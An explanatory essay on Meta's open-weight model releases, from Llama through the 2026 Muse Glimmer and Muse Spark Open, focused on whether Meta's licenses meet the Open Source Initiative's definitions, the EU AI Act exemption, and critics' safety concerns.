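On August 10, 2026, Meta released the weights of Muse Glimmer. Ars Technica's *With new open models, Meta pitches another reboot* (2026) reports that Meta also promised to open its more powerful Muse Spark 1.2 within weeks. The same day, Zuckerberg published an essay, "The Future is for Everyone", arguing that advanced AI should be distributed widely so that a few companies or governments don't control it. He opposed restricting open models, which he called a "positive and important force", according to Fox Business' *Zuckerberg lays out vision to put superintelligent AI in everyone's hands*.

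The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against uncontrolled AI development, asked why Meta thought anyone could control something "exponentially smarter, faster, and more capable". He wanted governments to pause advanced AI development. His objection concerns control rather than misuse, and it applies equally to a superintelligence that Meta keeps on its own servers. Zuckerberg's worry about concentrated power is also serious, but spreading power widely does not by itself make it safe to give everyone the same model.

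Meta rated Glimmer as moderate risk or lower in all three areas its framework covers. *Muse Glimmer 30B*, the model's documentation, marks the ratings for cyberattacks and loss of human control as "inferred". Inference may be sensible for a small model derived from a larger one that Meta had already tested, but it is weaker evidence than a direct test.

The larger release came on October 15. Meta says in *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) that it gave the model extra safety training and that the model met the company's thresholds for release. Lambert (2026), in *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed*, thinks it is probably Muse Spark 1.2 with that training added, which lowered its score on a general index of ability by about one point. The extra training should help against casual misuse. Meta published some results with the weights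 and promised a full evaluation report "soon". Releasing the model before the full report would matter less for a closed model, which Meta could withdraw if outside experts found a mistake in the report.

How much harm Muse Spark Open adds also depends on what it is compared with. Lambert places it behind two Chinese open-weight models released that summer, GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3. It probably gives an attacker little that those models don't, unless it is unusually strong in some dangerous subject. But it adds a great deal compared with a search engine, because it was built to carry out long programming tasks on its own.

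Three days earlier, Meta had introduced its most capable models in *Muse Wonder* (2026) and kept their weights closed. Kitson (2026), citing Bloomberg, reports in *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open* that Alexandr Wang said Meta generally keeps its most advanced technology closed for security and performance reasons. The security reason is close to critics' argument about Llama that some models are too capable to release to everyone. Kitson also reports Zuckerberg's recent suggestion that it could be dangerous for competitors to keep their most powerful models secret, which is in some tension with Meta's security reason.

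Meta may also have a commercial reason. Zuckerberg argued in 2024 that releasing weights for free doesn't undercut Meta's revenue, but that argument is harder to make for Muse Wonder, which Meta offers to developers through an API.

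## Whether the Llama license is open source

Unlike safety critics, who object that Meta releases too much, advocates of open source software object that the Llama license is too restrictive. It excludes some people and some uses, yet Meta advertises the models as open source.

People disagree about whether Llama is open partly because the word has several meanings, and a model can be open in one sense but not in others. In everyday speech, people often call Llama open because anyone can download its weights. Programmers and lawyers usually ask whether the license lets everyone use the model for any purpose. Researchers may care more about whether the developer has published enough about the training data and code for them to study how the model was made and build a similar one.

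### The two definitions

The Open Source Initiative, an American nonprofit, has maintained the Open Source Definition since 1998. Two of the definition's ten criteria for software licenses matter most for Llama. Point 5 prohibits discrimination against any person or group, so an open source license can't exclude a company's competitors. Point 6 prohibits restrictions on using the software in a particular field, such as business or genetic research, so the license can't exclude arms makers either.

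The Open Source Initiative does not allow open source licenses to restrict uses, even for technology that people can misuse, reasoning that nobody knows in advance what software will be good for. Engineers have put the Linux kernel into medical devices, airplanes and rockets without having to ask permission.

These criteria are about software licenses, and a language model is more than software. A programmer can study and rebuild a program from its source code, but cannot tell from a model's weights what text the developer trained it on. In October 2024 the Initiative published a separate Open Source AI Definition to deal with this. It requires that people be free to use, study, modify and share the system for any purpose. The developer must also release the weights, the code for training and running the model, and enough information about the training data for a skilled person to build a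 substantially equivalent system. The developer does not have to publish the data itself, which some open source programmers thought too lenient.

### The terms of the license

Meta has written a new license for each version of Llama, and some of the terms have changed along the way.

| Term | Versions | Conflict with the Open Source Definition |
|---|---|---|
| Companies with more than 700 million monthly users need a separate license | Llama 2 to Llama 4 | Point 5 |
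| Users must follow Meta's acceptable use policy | Llama 2 to Llama 4 | Point 6 |
| No using outputs to improve other language models | Llama 2 and Llama 3 | Point 6 |
| A model trained on outputs must have a name beginning with "Llama" | Llama 3.1 to Llama 4 | Debatable |
| No rights to multimodal models for people and companies based in the European Union | Llama 3.2 and Llama 4 | Point 5 |

The user threshold drew attention as soon as Llama 2 came out. Fortune (2023) called it a "little-noticed clause" that locked out Meta's rivals, and discussed ByteDance, the owner of TikTok. Meta counts users in the calendar month before a model's release, so for Llama 2 it counted users in June 2023.

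Meta's *Llama 3.2 Community License Agreement* (2024) requires a company to request a license from Meta if its products had more than 700 million monthly users in the calendar month before the model's release. A startup that had 5 million users in August 2024, the month before Llama 3.2 came out, could therefore keep using that model without asking Meta, even if it grew to 800 million users by 2027. But if Meta released another Llama in 2027 on the same terms, the startup would have to request a license, which Meta could refuse "in its sole discretion", and it could not use the new model in the meantime.

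The clause is therefore milder than it sounds, because it applies only to a short list of very large companies, and later growth doesn't add a company to the list for a given model. It still breaks point 5, which has no exception for small or wealthy groups. The startup's position in 2027 also shows why the rule exists, since a company that built its whole product on Llama would need a competitor's permission to upgrade.

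Far more people have to follow the acceptable use policy. It is part of the license, so a forbidden use is a breach of contract, though Meta has little practical means of stopping a determined violator. The policy bans plainly harmful uses, such as helping to build weapons, but some of its bans also rule out useful work. For example, Meta prohibits using Llama to run critical infrastructure, so a city water utility could not use it to help operate its treatment plant.

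Meta has loosened its rule on outputs. The Llama 2 license barred people from using the model or its outputs to improve any other large language model. Meta kept the ban for Llama 3 and dropped it for Llama 3.1. *Llama 3 versus LLama 3.1 License Terms* (2024) compares the two texts and shows that Meta also extended a naming rule. Developers already had to put "Llama 3" at the start of the name of any model they made using Llama and distributed, and the Llama 3.1 license applied a similar rule to models trained on Llama's outputs. A company can now train its own small tutoring model on practice questions written by Llama, but if it distributes the model, it has to call it something like Llama-Tutor. The naming rule is mostly a nuisance, and the Open Source Initiative did not base its case on it.

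Meta's *Llama 4 Acceptable Use Policy*, rather than the license itself, contains the European exclusion. It withholds the rights to multimodal models, which handle images as well as text, from individuals domiciled in the EU and companies with their principal place of business there. They may still use products that others have built with these models. The exclusion for Llama 3.2 left the text-only models available, but both of the Llama 4 models that Meta released are multimodal, so developers based in the EU had no license to build on either. One participant on the Open Source Initiative's forum quoted the exclusion next to the license's grant of "worldwide" rights. Meta had told Axios in July 2024 that it would keep its multimodal models out of the EU because European regulation was unpredictable.

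Under a clause that the Initiative's posts do not mention, the license also withdraws the right to use Llama 3.2 from anyone who sues a company, claiming that the model or its outputs infringe their intellectual property. A publisher that uses the model and then sues Meta for training it on the publisher's books would have to delete the model. In the license, Meta calls the model "Meta's proprietary Llama 3.2" and does not use the words "open source".

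### The Open Source Initiative's criticism

The Open Source Initiative responded to Llama 2 within days in *Meta’s LLaMa license is not Open Source*. It welcomed Meta's move to give more people access to powerful AI, but accused the company of confusing open source with "resources available to some users under some conditions". It said the user threshold conflicted with point 5 of the Open Source Definition and the acceptable use policy with point 6. It objected to Meta calling Llama 2 open source, which it said it had asked the company to correct, but not to Meta's wish to keep competitors from using the model.

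The Initiative also objected to the requirement to obey the law. Laws differ between countries, and some are unjust. A journalist might break the license by using Llama to write an article that a dictatorship forbids. Most people already have to obey the law where they live, so the clause adds less than the other restrictions, but it gives Meta a contractual claim it wouldn't otherwise have.

Meta did not change its wording. After publishing its AI definition, the Open Source Initiative wrote in *Meta's LLaMa license is still not Open Source* that the license still failed points 5 and 6 of the older Open Source Definition. It said the license also failed "freedom 0", the Free Software Foundation's name for the freedom to run a program for any purpose. There was "no need to bring up the new Open Source AI Definition" to see this, it added. That matters for judging Meta's replies, several of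 which are about the new definition.

The later post overstates the restriction when it describes the newer licenses as "excluding any persons in the European Union from using the model". The exclusion covers only multimodal models and exempts users of finished products, but it still violates point 5.

Meta's critics want different things. If Meta dropped its acceptable use policy to satisfy the Open Source Initiative, it would give up its contractual right to object when somebody used Llama for a weapon. Critics worried about misuse would be unlikely to welcome that, even if they think the policy is weak.

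### Meta's replies

Nick Clegg answered the critics most bluntly in the interview with Goldman in late 2024. He said their argument reminded him of people who insist that vinyl is the only proper way to listen to music. He argued that only a handful of scientific and low-performing models would meet the definition, and that "no one has copyright IP ownership over these two English words."

Clegg had a good point about the Open Source Initiative's AI definition. It excludes nearly every model people want to use, so it may not help them much in choosing one. When the Initiative tested the definition on existing models, five passed, including Pythia, OLMo and Google's T5. These were research models, and none was close to the best of 2024.

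The older definition is much easier to meet, because a company only has to choose a suitable license. Mistral, a French company, had been releasing capable models under Apache 2.0, a standard open source license, since 2023. In September 2024 Alibaba did the same with most sizes of Qwen 2.5. Meta could have used such a license without publishing any training data.

Nobody owns the phrase, so the Initiative can't forbid Meta to use it, but Meta's use of it could still mislead people. Clegg could argue more convincingly that the meaning has shifted, and that people who hear "open source AI" now expect only weights they can download. Much of the press does use the phrase that way, which gives this version some support. However, Goldman reports the Initiative's observation that Google and Microsoft had stopped using the term for such models and switched to "open weights". The Initiative accused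 Meta of "polluting" the vocabulary by not doing the same.

Joelle Pineau had been more conciliatory in an interview with The Verge in October 2023, acknowledging that Llama 2 was not fully open and defending the limits as a balance between the benefits of sharing and the possible costs to Meta's business. Pineau also argued that existing licenses did not suit AI models, which learn from large amounts of other people's material. A model might, for example, reproduce a copyrighted passage and expose its user to a lawsuit.

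This is a fair case for new kinds of license, but it doesn't justify the terms in dispute. Meta deals with liability elsewhere in the Llama 3.2 license, where it disclaims all warranties and makes users cover third-party claims over their use of the model. It could have kept those sections and removed the user threshold. The business reason, which Pineau was candid about, explains the threshold better. But it is a reason for not making Llama open source, and the Initiative accepted that Meta was entitled to make that choice.

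When the AI definition came out in October 2024, a Meta spokesperson told The Verge that the company agreed with the Initiative on many things but not on this. The spokesperson said that there was "no single open source AI definition" and that older definitions did not cover the complexities of modern models. The claim about older definitions is Meta's only challenge to the Open Source Definition itself, and it is partly right. The definition depends on software having source code, and people disagree about what the equivalent is for a model. The Initiative acknowledged this doubt in 2023, when it wrote "even assuming the term can be validly applied" to a large language model. Points 5 and 6 of the definition, however, concern who may use something and for what, and a ban on large competitors is as easy to recognize in a model license as in a conventional software license.

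Meta has reasonable objections to the Open Source Initiative's authority and to its newer standard, but has not shown that the Llama license meets the older one. Al-Dahle used the phrase "open source" in the December 2024 post without addressing the dispute.

Nathan Lambert, who was outside Meta, defended Llama on more practical grounds. He told Goldman that people might quibble over definitions, but that more than 90% of the open source AI models then in use were based on Llama and "the community needs Llama models." Llama's wide use probably mattered more than the definition to a small business with no plans to compete with Meta.

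### What else Meta keeps back

Even with a different license, Llama would not meet the Open Source AI Definition, because Meta discloses far too little about its training data for a researcher to build an equivalent model. For Llama 4, Meta names only broad categories of data. Stanford CRFM's *Meta Transparency Report* lists them as publicly available data, licensed data, and information from Meta's products, including public Instagram and Facebook posts and people's conversations with Meta AI. These categories show only roughly where the text came from, and nobody outside Meta has the product data.

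Meta has also disclosed less about Llama 4 than about Llama 3 in some respects. It published a long technical report on Llama 3, but the OSAI Index, a European catalog of how open AI models are, lists no paper, preprint or datasheet (a document describing a model's training data) for Llama 4. The index does rate Llama 4's model card, a shorter summary of the model and its tests, as adequate.

### What depends on the label

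In the European Union, the label can have legal consequences. Article 53 of the AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to prepare technical documentation for regulators and give information to companies that build on their models. Developers are exempt from both duties if they release a model under a free and open source license and publish its weights and basic information about it. They must still have a policy for complying with copyright law and publish a summary of the training data.

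The European Commission interprets the exemption narrowly. Its July 2025 guidelines list user thresholds and separate commercial licenses among the terms that disqualify a license. On that reading, the 700-million-user clause alone would disqualify Llama from the exemption, even if Meta calls the model open source.

The license does not affect whether the most capable models qualify for the EU AI Act's open-source exemption, because the exemption excludes models that carry "systemic risk" (Constantin, 2026, *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic*). The Act presumes such risk when training used more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. A common estimate is six operations per weight for each token, or piece of text, in the training data. Meta trained the largest Llama 3.1, which has 405 billion weights, on about 15.6 trillion tokens, so training took about 6 × 405 billion ×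 15.6 trillion, or 3.8 × 10^25, operations. That is nearly four times the threshold, so Meta could not have claimed the exemption for this model even under Apache 2.0.

The label also affects ordinary businesses. A company's lawyers may already have approved Apache 2.0 for other software, so they can approve a model that uses it with little further review. With Llama, they have to review Meta's terms, and do so again for the next version.

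### Muse Glimmer and Muse Spark Open

Meta returned to open weights in August 2026 with Muse Glimmer, which it released under Apache 2.0. The license lets people use the model for any purpose, change it and sell what they make, provided they keep the legal notices and mark the files they have changed. They don't need Meta's permission, regardless of how many users they have or where they live. In *Introducing Muse Glimmer*, Willison (2026) called the license "a step up from the janky Llama licenses of old", and Hugging Face's *Meta is back with Muse Glimmer* (2026) described the model as open source.

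*Meta's Bold Open-Weight Bet Is Meant to Muse Developers* (Saini, 2026) quotes Amanda Brock, who heads the British open source organization OpenUK, as saying that the new models come with "a true open source licence without any commercial restrictions". Brock added that Glimmer is not fully open source, because Meta released the weights but not the training data, code and other components. Glimmer resolves the complaint the Initiative made in 2023, but not the one about studying and rebuilding the model. It also weakens the argument that standard licenses don't suit AI models, although Glimmer is small and Meta had less to lose by giving it away.

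Meta returned to its own license terms for Muse Spark Open, the much larger model it released that October. Meta says the Muse Model License has "limited commercial terms, which allow many developers to use the model for free". Riley (2026) reports in *Meta releases 816B-parameter Muse Spark Open for coding and agent work* that a company needs a separate agreement if it sells the model as a hosted service and has had more than $20 million in gross revenue over 12 months. Products built on the model must carry the label "Built with Muse Spark Open", and Meta forbids military and critical infrastructure uses.

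Under those terms, a bank with billions in revenue could use the model in its own software for free, while a hosting company with $25 million in revenue would have to negotiate. The new threshold is narrower than Llama's in that it applies only to companies that sell access to the model, but it covers much smaller firms. If Meta does not fix the date on which it counts revenue, a hosting startup could also grow past the threshold later, which could not happen to the startup that built on Llama 3.2.

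The license would fail points 5 and 6 for much the same reasons as Llama's. This time, though, Meta called the model "open-weight" in its announcement, the term Google and Microsoft had adopted two years earlier, instead of "open source".
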